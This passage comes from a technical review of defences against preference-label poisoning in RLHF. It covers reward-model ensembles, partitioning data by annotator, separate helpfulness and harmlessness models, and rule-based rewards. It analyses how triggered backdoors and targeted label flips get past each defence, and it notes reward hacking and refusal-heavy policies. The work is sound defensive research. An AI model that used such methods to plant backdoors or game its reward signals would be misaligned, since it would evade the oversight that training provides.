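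*WARM*, by Ramé and colleagues, aims to address policies that drift away from the responses in the preference data, and inconsistent labels, which arise partly because human labelers fall back on simple criteria such as length and bullet points. Neither problem involves an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt.

Some designs keep several scores but use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that attach several small output layers to one shared network, and others that use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of trainable weights added to a common model. It cites a comparison in which the adapters did better against reward hacking. Sharing more of the network reduces compute but makes the ensemble members more alike.

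A developer can also use an ensemble before training the final reward model. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a released model, describes using ensembles to relabel preference data. Cohere then trains a single reward model for online preference learning, evaluation and filtering. In that pipeline, the ensemble could help against poisoning only by correcting false labels, because no averaging reduces the final reward model's errors.

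### Tests with noisy labels and reward hacking

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment so that they had a known truth to measure against. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they reversed 25% of the labels at random in one version of the dataset. They trained five smaller reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs, and used them to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

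The experiments tested for overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The worst-case and uncertainty-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did overoptimize on the noisy labels. Under PPO, the two conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy perform noticeably worse.

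The variance among the ensemble members helps explain these results. It started much higher with noisy labels, and during PPO it grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% when the objective penalized variance. The policy had been drifting towards responses that one or another member scored too highly, and the penalty removed the incentive to do so. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth made little further difference.

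All five ensemble members trained on the same data, including the false labels. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Each member used the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks and came to a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members share a pretraining run with ensembles whose members don't.

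The reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. This diversity helped ensembles in best-of-N selection on the same task. As judged by a larger reward model, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Of the rules tested for combining the ensemble's scores, the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was inferior overall. This is in tension with the case for conservative scoring in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments, perhaps partly because real and simulated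 preferences differ.

Even the separately pretrained ensembles had flaws that all their members shared. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries about twice as long as before, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Policies trained to be helpful came to answer in lists about half the time, although preferred and rejected responses each contained only about 8% lists. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) says that ensembles and weight averaging improve robustness but don't fully remove the blind spots that a policy can exploit.

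Reward models with different pretraining came to prefer lists, even though the labels gave no obvious reason to. This is the most worrying result for anyone hoping an ensemble will outvote an attacker, because a preference that every triggered label supports should be even easier for all the models to learn. This is an inference, since neither study included an attacker.

### Why consistent false labels are harder to outvote

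Randomly reversing labels shrinks a reward gap without changing its sign, as the 5% case in the worked example showed. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the same formula still gives a gap of $\ln 3$, or about +1.1. An ensemble member may memorize some false labels, and which ones depends partly on its starting weights and the order of the data. Members with different seeds therefore make somewhat different mistakes, which averaging reduces.

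Suppose each member's reward gap is the true gap plus an error $b$ that all members share and an error $e_i$ of its own, where the individual errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the mean is then

$$b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{k} \text{ around } b$$

Averaging five members cuts the variance to a fifth but does not change $b$. A triggered backdoor belongs almost entirely in $b$, because prompts with the trigger have few or no correct labels to counteract the poisoned ones. Every member that trains on those pairs is pushed towards the same reversed ranking. For an ensemble that varies only the seed, the realistic case in the table above is therefore $m = 5$, where all the rules fail. Disagreement between members can't reveal the backdoor either, because they agree.

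*SAFER* (2025) shows that flipping selected preference labels can do more damage than flipping random ones, though it tested only single reward models and used no trigger. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 after reversing between 0.5% and 5% of the labels. They chose the labels either at random or by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find the preference pairs that mattered most for safety.

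| Reward model | Labels reversed | Safety score, random flips | Safety score, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1B | 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 |
| 3B | 0.5% | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 3B | 5% | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random flips made almost no difference to safety at any flip rate. Deliberately selected flips lowered the models' safety scores by about 20 points at a 5% flip rate, but left their scores on ordinary chat at 90 or above. Success against random noise in this setting would therefore be very weak evidence that a defence works, since the noise did hardly any harm.

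Ensemble members with different pretraining might not all learn the trigger. The closest evidence comes from Rando and Tramèr, who trained 7B and 13B reward models from different base models on similarly poisoned data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the models misranked 71.8% and 71.3% of triggered test pairs. If the test pairs were the same, the models' errors must overlap on at least 43% of them (71.8 plus 71.3 minus 100), and averaging their scores would fail on all of those. At 0.5%, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of only 12%. So an ensemble may help more at 0.5% poisoning than at the 5% that a working backdoor needed.

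An adaptive attacker would plan for the whole ensemble. Several output layers on the same frozen network share their features, so in Kusaka and colleagues' analysis, labels that steer one of them steer all of them at no extra cost. Separately pretrained members each add their own set of equations. If each of five had 4,096 features, the attacker would face 20,480 equations instead of 4,096. With 42,500 pairs to choose from, that still leaves some freedom to look for a cheaper set of flips, though much less than before. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

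*SAFER* cites COBRA, a framework by Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025) that uses a consensus-based reward to mitigate malicious feedback from annotators. Any consensus method needs enough members whose training data the attacker has not poisoned, so how the data is divided matters at least as much as how the members vote.

### Giving each member different data

If each preference pair goes to only one ensemble member, each false label can corrupt only that member. Deep Partition Aggregation uses this idea to defend classifiers. It assigns every training example to one of $k$ separate groups, trains a model on each group and takes a majority vote. COPA applies the approach to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions.

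An attacker who controls $a$ examples can change at most $a$ votes, and each changed vote reduces the winning margin by two. The attacker therefore cannot change the winner on a pair if the margin without the attack was more than $2a$. If every clean member would have ranked the pair correctly, $k$ needs to be at least $2a + 1$.

For preference data, the required number of members becomes impractical. The harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned contains about 42,500 pairs, so the 0.5% rate that made their reward models unreliable corresponds to 212 false pairs. Outvoting them would take at least 425 members, each trained on about 100 pairs. At a 5% rate, it would take 4,251 members with 10 pairs each. Reward models trained on so little data would often be wrong, so even more members would be needed. If only 60% of members ranked a pair correctly before the attack, withstanding 212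 false pairs would take 2,121 members with 20 pairs each.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which each false pair completely spoils a different member. One triggered pair among 100 may not teach a reward model anything lasting about the trigger, so fewer members could work in practice, though without any guarantee. But randomly splitting the data into only five groups offers little protection. Each group would receive about 42 of the 212 false pairs and 8,500 pairs in total, which is the same 0.5% poisoning rate as before. Experiments would have to show whether 42 examples are enough to plant a trigger.

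Splitting the data by annotator makes better use of the same five members. If 40 annotators contribute equally and each member trains on the work of eight of them, one dishonest annotator can reach only one member, and the other four would never train on the trigger. In the worked example that means $m = 1$, where the mean gap is +2.0 and the median gap is +3.0. A separate reward model for each annotator would tolerate up to 19 dishonest annotators out of 40, provided that every model trained on an honest annotator's data ranked the pair correctly. With 42,500 pairs, each model would have about 1,060 to train on.

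Concentrating the poison in one member could make that member more confident in the reversed ranking, because one annotator's work is 2.5% of the whole dataset but 12.5% of that member's share. The median limits the effect, since a single extreme score cannot move it beyond the range of the clean members' scores. With the mean, one member with a gap below -12 would outweigh four with gaps of +3. The worst-case rule is the poorest choice of the three because it may follow the poisoned member even when all the others are clean. A developer who divides the data this way should probably prefer the median, even though Coste and colleagues had good reasons for preferring conservative rules when members share the same data.

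The method also needs reliable information about who supplied each label. A developer who downloads a public dataset often can't tell which pairs came from the same contributor, and a user who opens many accounts could get labels into the training data of many ensemble members. Honest annotators also disagree often, so a member trained on eight people's labels will reflect their tastes as well as any dishonesty among them.

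Theory suggests that full protection from dishonest labelers requires some loss of quality. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to pull the policy towards what they want. It shows that with existing RLHF algorithms, a single such labeler can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with the interests of the group. It also proves that any algorithm that removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, perform $k$ times worse than the optimal policy, where $k$ is the number of labelers. The typical loss may be much smaller, and a developer who only wants to limit the damage from one saboteur doesn't need to remove every incentive to misreport.

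### Guarantees without an ensemble

Disagreement among ensemble members is a poor measure of uncertainty when they were all trained on the same false labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) keep the pessimism but base the uncertainty on a confidence set, a range of reward functions that could plausibly be the true one. Their method learns this set along with a reward model, then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable function in the set. They prove guarantees for corrupted data, under various assumptions about how well the data covers the situations that matter.

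Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches training as it happens and chooses each false example in response. This fits developers who keep updating a model on user feedback. At each step the algorithm updates its parameters $\theta$ with a new example, and with probability $\epsilon$ that example comes from the attacker. If $\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ measures how well the parameters serve the attacker, then for any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average is at most

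$$\sup_{\theta,\; z^{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] + \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)$$

where $\theta'$ is the result of updating $\theta$ after the attacker has chosen the example $z^{\text{adv}}$. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the uncertainty penalty.) The bound holds because, over a long run, the increases and decreases in $\lambda$ nearly cancel, which leaves only the average of $\ell_{\text{adv}}$. A well-chosen $\lambda$ gives a tight bound, and the developer can then adjust the training algorithm to lower it.

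The defences that Bose and colleagues certify are regularization and added noise. Their simplest case, estimating an average by gradient descent, shows what regularization costs. With regularization strength $s$, the estimate settles on average at

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mu + \epsilon\, z^{\text{adv}}}{1+s}$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean and the attacker, for simplicity, always submits the same value. Let $\mu = 1$, $\epsilon = 5\%$ and $z^{\text{adv}} = -9$. Without regularization the attacker moves the estimate from 1.0 to 0.5. With $s = 1$ the attacker moves it by only 0.25, but the estimate would have been 0.5 even with no attacker at all. Bose and colleagues handle this trade-off by choosing the settings that minimize a weighted sum of ordinary loss and certified worst-case loss.

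They derive their bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers. Linear classifiers are relevant to reward models because, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, predicting which of two responses a labeler prefers amounts to classifying the difference between the responses' features. As with Kusaka and colleagues' analysis, though, these bounds assume fixed features, so they don't apply directly to a production reward model.

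## Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Many developers train a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model on different labels. Unlike the members of an ensemble, which are all supposed to estimate the same thing, these two models often disagree by design. When a user asks how to build a bomb, the helpfulness model should score full instructions above a refusal, and the harmlessness model should do the reverse. Because the models learn from different labels, a false label that corrupts one may leave the other intact. Whether that stops an attacker depends on which score takes priority when they conflict and on how separate the two sets of labels are.

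### Why developers split the score

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) compared collecting one overall preference for each pair with collecting separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on overall preferences, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate rankings but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

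*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its family of open models, gives a related reason. A single reward model would have to both pick the better response and tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, so using two models makes the task easier. Neither reason concerns poisoning, although higher agreement makes a dishonest annotator slightly easier to spot.

### The Llama 2 rule

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe responses. Write $R_s$ for the harmlessness model's score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness model's score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score is

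$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta then converted this score back to an unbounded scale and whitened it, a form of reward normalization. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of the unsafe responses. When the prompt is untagged, the helpfulness model alone determines the reward for those missed responses.

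To extend the worked example, suppose the clean helpfulness model scores the refusal at 0.0 and the harmful answer at 1.0, because the harmful answer does what the user asked. When the trigger is present, a heavily poisoned helpfulness model scores them at -3.0 and 3.0. The harmlessness scores are still 2.0 and -1.0 from the clean model, and -0.5 and 1.5 from the poisoned one. All these scores are on the unbounded scale, where the 0.15 threshold is about -1.7, so the threshold doesn't catch a harmful answer that scores -1.0 (0.27 on Meta's scale). It does catch the more blatant answer in the last column, which the clean harmlessness model scores at -2.2 (0.10).

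| Poisoned model | Reward gap, tagged prompt | Untagged, harmful answer missed | Untagged, harmful answer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +3.0 | -1.0 | +2.2 |
| Helpfulness only | +3.0 | -6.0 | -0.8 |
| Harmlessness only | -2.0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |

On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score isn't used, so even extreme poisoning of the helpfulness model has no effect. An attacker who poisons the harmlessness model gets the same -2.0 as in a pipeline with one reward model, so the split doesn't protect against that attack.

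Untagged prompts are less safe even without an attack, because the harmful answer wins if its harmlessness score is above the threshold. If its score is below the threshold, an attacker who can poison only the helpfulness model can't raise the answer's final score, which stays at -2.2. The attacker must instead push the refusal, and every other acceptable answer the policy might give, below that. An attacker who can poison the harmlessness model only has to raise the harmful answer from 0.10 to just above 0.15, without reversing any ranking, because the helpfulness model then determines the final score and ranks the harmful answer higher.

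So the rule protects against some attackers but makes the developer depend more on the people who label safety data. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator who labels harmlessness plants a backdoor aimed at harmful requests, which are the prompts a developer would tag. The attack requires annotators to write the prompts they judge, as Llama 2's annotators did.

An attacker who wants favourable mentions of Coca Cola is in a different position. Questions about soft drinks carry no safety tag, and a harmlessness model has no reason to object to praise for one, so poisoned helpfulness labels would decide the outcome alone. RankPoison is a mixed case, since it reversed harmlessness labels to make answers longer. Under the Llama 2 rule, that preference would affect tagged prompts and leave most ordinary questions alone. But the harmlessness model can also pull down a response to any prompt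 by scoring it below 0.15. A poisoned one could, for example, suppress criticism of a company in everyday conversations. (No experiment has tested these cases; they follow from the rule.)

### Safe RLHF and the limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues join the scores differently. They train a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$ on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful responses. The policy then maximizes reward subject to a limit on cost:

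$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, they introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d\big)\Big]$$

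Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which penalizes harmful responses more, and falls when the average is under it, which gives helpfulness more weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The method also did better than subtracting the cost with a fixed weight, at all seven weights they tried. These results all relied on honest crowdworkers.

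*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the training loss with a factor of $1/(1+\lambda)$ in front, which makes the combined score a weighted average. If $g_r$ is the helpfulness model's gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, and $g_c$ is the harmful answer's cost minus the refusal's, the combined gap is roughly

$$\frac{g_r + \lambda\, g_c}{1+\lambda}$$

If each cost in the example is the negative of the harmlessness score, then $g_c = 3$ for a clean cost model and $g_c = -2$ for a poisoned one. The helpfulness gap is $-1$ when clean and $-6$ when poisoned.

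| Poisoned model | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Helpfulness only | -3.0 | -1.5 | +0.75 |
| Cost only | -1.3 | -1.5 | -1.75 |

Unlike the Llama 2 rule on a tagged prompt, this objective allows a poisoned helpfulness model to outweigh the cost model whenever $\lambda$ is small enough, here below 2. Raising $\lambda$ prevents this, but it makes matters worse if the cost model is the poisoned one, because the penalty then falls on refusals. In that case, a developer who responds to safety worries by tightening the limit would strengthen the backdoor.

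In principle $\lambda$ adjusts itself, but it responds to the average cost over all prompts. Dai and colleagues first apply the limit to every response, then replace it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. If 1% of training prompts contain the trigger and the policy answers all of them harmfully, the average cost under a clean cost model rises by only 0.03 in the example (1% of 3.0). A policy already well under the limit would stay under it, so $\lambda$ would not increase. A well-behaved policy also tends to have a low $\lambda$, which is when a poisoned helpfulness model has the most influence on the policy. With a poisoned cost model, the average may not rise at all, since triggered harmful answers count as harmless.

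Researchers have since tightened the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. This guarantee could help against poisoned helpfulness labels if the trigger appeared often enough in the check. It would not help against a poisoned cost model, because it applies to learned costs, which are no more reliable than the labels used to learn them.

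### Extra labels and shared data

Both pipelines ask annotators for more than a ranking, which hinders an attacker who only reverses rankings. Llama 2's annotators also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and Meta excluded every pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe. Reversing the ranking of a refusal and a harmful answer produces such a pair, so the attacker would also have to falsify the safety labels, for instance by marking both responses safe. Those false labels would not stand out, because both responses were labeled safe in 47% of the pairs in the safety data.

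Safe RLHF keeps such pairs but trains the cost model on both kinds of label. If $c_1$ is the cost of the response ranked more harmful, $c_2$ is the cost of the other, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

If an attacker reverses the ranking of every triggered pair but the safety labels stay correct, the first term pushes the refusal's cost above the harmful answer's, and the other two push the opposite way. If the cost model can fit triggered prompts separately, the loss is lowest when both costs are exactly zero. (With the refusal's cost at $-t$ and the harmful answer's at $t$, the derivative vanishes only when $\sigma(2t) = \sigma(-t)$, so $t = 0$.) The attack cancels the cost model's preference for the refusal without reversing it. In the example,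 even that would leave the choice to the helpfulness model, which mildly prefers the harmful answer. The protection also lasts only while someone honest supplies the safety labels. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers provided the safety labels as well as both rankings.

The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets cover the same pairs of responses, so one dishonest crowdworker could corrupt both reward models. The helpfulness-only row in the tables above therefore doesn't apply to most insiders.

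Llama 2's models look more separate but share data as well. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data, mixed with samples of its safety data and of public datasets. The harmlessness model trained on all of Meta's safety data and all of Anthropic's public harmlessness data, plus helpfulness data that made up 10% of the mixture. A poisoned batch of safety labels would therefore reach the harmlessness model in full and the helpfulness model in part. A poisoned batch of helpfulness labels would reach the harmlessness model more thinly. If the two pools were the same size, about 110 of every 1,000 poisoned helpfulness pairs would end up there. (The pool sizes are an assumption made for illustration.)

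Meta had a good reason to mix in 10% helpfulness data, which especially improved the harmlessness model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. The public data is a more obvious weakness. Rando and Tramèr poisoned Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same dataset Meta used, so anyone who had tampered with the copy Meta downloaded could have directly influenced the model whose score determined the reward for tagged prompts.

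Test results also suggest that the two models learned many of the same preferences. On Meta's safety pairs, the harmlessness model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On pairs where the annotators called one response significantly better, agreement rose to 94.3% and 89.9%. Llama 2's helpfulness model was evidently less likely to reward harmful answers than the hypothetical one above, so the rule probably worked better on untagged prompts than the example implies. Because the two models usually agree on clear-cut safety pairs, disagreement on prompts containing a particular string could be a sign of poisoning. The Llama 2 rule doesn't check for such disagreement, and the check would fail if the poisoned data had reached both models.

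### Pipelines since 2025

Recent reports show that developers still use separate reward models, though in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 preference pairs and a harmlessness model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. Every general query belongs to one dataset or the other, and only the matching model scores the response. This resembles the Llama 2 rule without the threshold. As a result, a poisoned harmlessness model can't lower the scores of responses to queries in the helpfulness dataset, but even a clean one can't catch harmful responses to them.

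The attacker would also have different labels to falsify. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the helpfulness pairs, so no human annotator could reverse one, though the prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. The harmlessness model learned from single responses instead of pairs. An attacker who labelled only triggered harmful answers as safe would probably teach it that the trigger itself means safe. Triggered refusals would then score higher too, leaving little gap between their scores and those of harmful answers. A reliable backdoor would need triggered refusals labelled unsafe as well. This is an inference from the training method. The developers also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. This short exposure may limit poisoning too, since a second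 epoch of PPO was enough to make Rando and Tramèr's 3% attack succeed.

Meta has used a harmlessness model to offset a signal it knew to be unreliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses users of the company's chatbot would react to with a heart. Users rarely send hearts to refusals, so the model sometimes penalized appropriate ones. Filtering the data with a light safety classifier helped only marginally. The team kept the adversarial examples in the training set and relied on a separate harmlessness model, trained on expert labels, to correct the bias.

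They then optimized a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varying the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both runs, so the harmlessness model only limited the damage. At the higher weight, the policy learned to say goodbye for no reason, because users often send a heart at the end of a conversation. This bias came from ordinary user behaviour, whereas an attacker would have aimed for something more specific.

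Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, but Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in training, which left about 100,000 hearts in a million examples. An attacker could therefore supply 1% of the positive examples with 1,000 reactions. The harmlessness model scored only responses to adversarial safety prompts, while the heart model scored only responses to production prompts. If a triggered request entered through production data, the harmlessness model would never score the answer, so any protection would have to come from the policy generalizing from the safety prompts.

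Other developers get their safety score from other sources. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses a safety classifier as the reward. With the classifier alone, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A hybrid reward that penalized excessive refusals raised the safety rate from about 60% to over 97% without that side effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge with a set scoring rule, applied in a safety environment that makes up 5% of the training mixture. The safety model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) takes written guidelines as an input and returns a graded score. In all three, one component's safety judgment still counts most, but an attacker may be able to corrupt it through a classifier's training data or a judge's instructions instead of preference labels.

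Research code often uses ready-made models. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) takes both its helpfulness model and its harmlessness cost model from one earlier project. Reusing models this way carries over any poisoning in the original data and gives a single supplier control of both scores.

### The nearest experiments

None of the three full RLHF poisoning experiments used separate reward models. Rando and Tramèr came closest in the run that included Anthropic's helpfulness data. They suspected that optimizing for harmlessness alone might teach the policy not to answer, which could keep the backdoor from generalizing to new prompts. Adding helpfulness data did not change how well the backdoor generalized.

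That result provides little evidence about separate models. Rando and Tramèr used all the labels to train one reward model, so there was no clean score to oppose the poisoned one. They also ran the test at a 3% poisoning rate, at which the standard universal attack fails after one epoch of PPO. The test could therefore show that helpfulness data doesn't make a weak attack succeed, but not whether such data would weaken an attack that works. A proper test would have been feasible, since they built their code on the Safe RLHF repository, which Dai and colleagues released for training with separate reward and cost models.

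*Best-of-Venom* offers better evidence for keeping data sources apart. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to approximate an attacker who could poison the supervised fine-tuning data but not the reward model. The clean model picked few planted mentions until most of the samples contained one.

The test may understate the benefit. Its policies had already been fine-tuned on outputs selected by the poisoned reward model, which is how the planted mentions became a majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not fine-tune any policy on outputs selected by the clean model. Selecting with the clean model from the start would have discarded most of the mentions in the first round, and they might never have become common.

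However, the clean model scored the same quality that the attacker had corrupted. A harmlessness model trained on clean safety labels would probably not penalize a polite mention of Coca Cola. The experiment therefore supports adding a second score from a model trained on clean data for the same criterion. It supports the Llama 2 or Safe RLHF split only where the attack produces something the harmlessness model was trained to penalize.

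Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the reward model and supervised fine-tuning. The same advice applies to two reward models. A developer could assign the safety data to the most carefully vetted annotators, since the harmlessness model determines the reward on the most dangerous prompts, and have one group rank the responses and another label them safe or unsafe. The developer would use public datasets for at most one of the two models. The harmlessness model would still need some helpfulness data to distinguish between two safe responses, and the developer would have to collect that data from the trusted group as well.

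## Rule-based rewards added to a learned reward

A harmlessness model learns from labels, so the developer still has to trust the people who supply them. A rule-based reward replaces most of those labels with written instructions that the grader applies to each answer.

According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has added rule-based rewards to a learned reward since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe-completions, a form of training that does not limit the model to either complying or refusing.

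### From written rules to a score

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, which starts with a helpful-only reward model. Annotators ranked its training pairs by helpfulness alone, and none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe. The safety data is a separate set of about 6,700 conversations, each calling for one of three response types. A hard refusal apologizes briefly and says that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for users who mention self-harm, adds sympathy. The third type is compliance, for requests that only look dangerous.

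The reward is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or includes disallowed content. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of them. The grader receives a prompt that describes the policy and gives a few examples. The probability it assigns to "yes" for each proposition becomes a feature, $\phi_i(x,y)$.

Rules then sort answers into five classes according to which propositions are true. When a prompt calls for a hard refusal, an answer that apologizes and declines is ideal, one that lectures the user ranks lower, and one with disallowed content ranks lowest. Mu and colleagues estimate the probability of each class by multiplying the relevant proposition probabilities and normalizing, and they use these five numbers as further features. That makes 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type. The total reward is

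$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the learned reward model's score.

The weights $w_i$ come from synthetic comparisons. For each safety prompt, the helpful-only model writes four answers to order, typically one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable, and the rules determine which should win. For a pair in which $y_a$ should beat $y_b$, the hinge loss

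$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Minimizing the average over all pairs takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. No annotator ranks anything. The only human labels cover 518 answers, for which the researchers marked by hand which propositions were true so that they could tune the grader's prompts.

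These results show that the method needs a capable grader. Compute is given relative to the largest model, which was about the size of GPT-4. A ranking error is a comparison in which a worse answer gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Compute | Mean accuracy on propositions | Accuracy on disallowed content | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
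| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader is nearly always wrong about disallowed content, yet the total reward misranks only 5.2% of hard-refusal comparisons. One likely reason is that fitting can give a negative weight to a feature that is consistently wrong. This corrects only mistakes that appear in the fitting data.

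### Results without an attacker

Mu and colleagues compared policies trained with three reward setups: a helpful-only reward model, a reward model also trained on human safety labels, and the helpful-only model plus rule-based rewards. Human evaluators checked how often each policy avoided disallowed content on unsafe prompts and how often it avoided refusing safe ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

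| Policy | No disallowed content | No over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy had the best balance but was not the safest. Its lead over the helpful-only policy was modest, and only 70 of the 353 prompts in this evaluation called for a refusal. An automated evaluation on more prompts ranked the three policies in the same order by F1, but it is a less independent check because it used the same propositions as the rule-based policy's training.

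Two further runs added rule-based rewards to flawed reward models. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data, which encouraged over-refusal, cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusals by 10 points and also made the policy safer. These runs are the closest evidence that rules can correct a bad learned reward.

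However, neither reward model had been poisoned. Unlike a triggered backdoor, their flaws appeared on ordinary prompts, so the synthetic comparisons exposed them and the fitted weights could compensate for them.

Mu and colleagues also describe an accident that bears on how much data an attacker might need to poison. In their first run with human safety data, the policy refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. They traced this to the reward model's training data, in which only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of that dataset and none of its labels were false, yet its imbalance was enough to make the policy refuse a whole class of requests. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of the data to plant a universal backdoor. The two figures aren't directly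 comparable, partly because the safety data also made up 3% of the fine-tuning examples, but the accident makes it harder to dismiss attacks at low poisoning rates.

The researchers fixed the data by adding refusals as bad examples. Because they used only the corrected reward model in the comparisons above, they did not test whether adding rules could have compensated for the flaws in the uncorrected model, which was the worst one.

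### Rules on top of a poisoned reward model

Neither Mu and colleagues nor any of the poisoning experiments described earlier added rules to a deliberately poisoned reward model. What would happen has to be calculated, here with the invented scores of the running example. Let $g$ be the learned reward gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, and let

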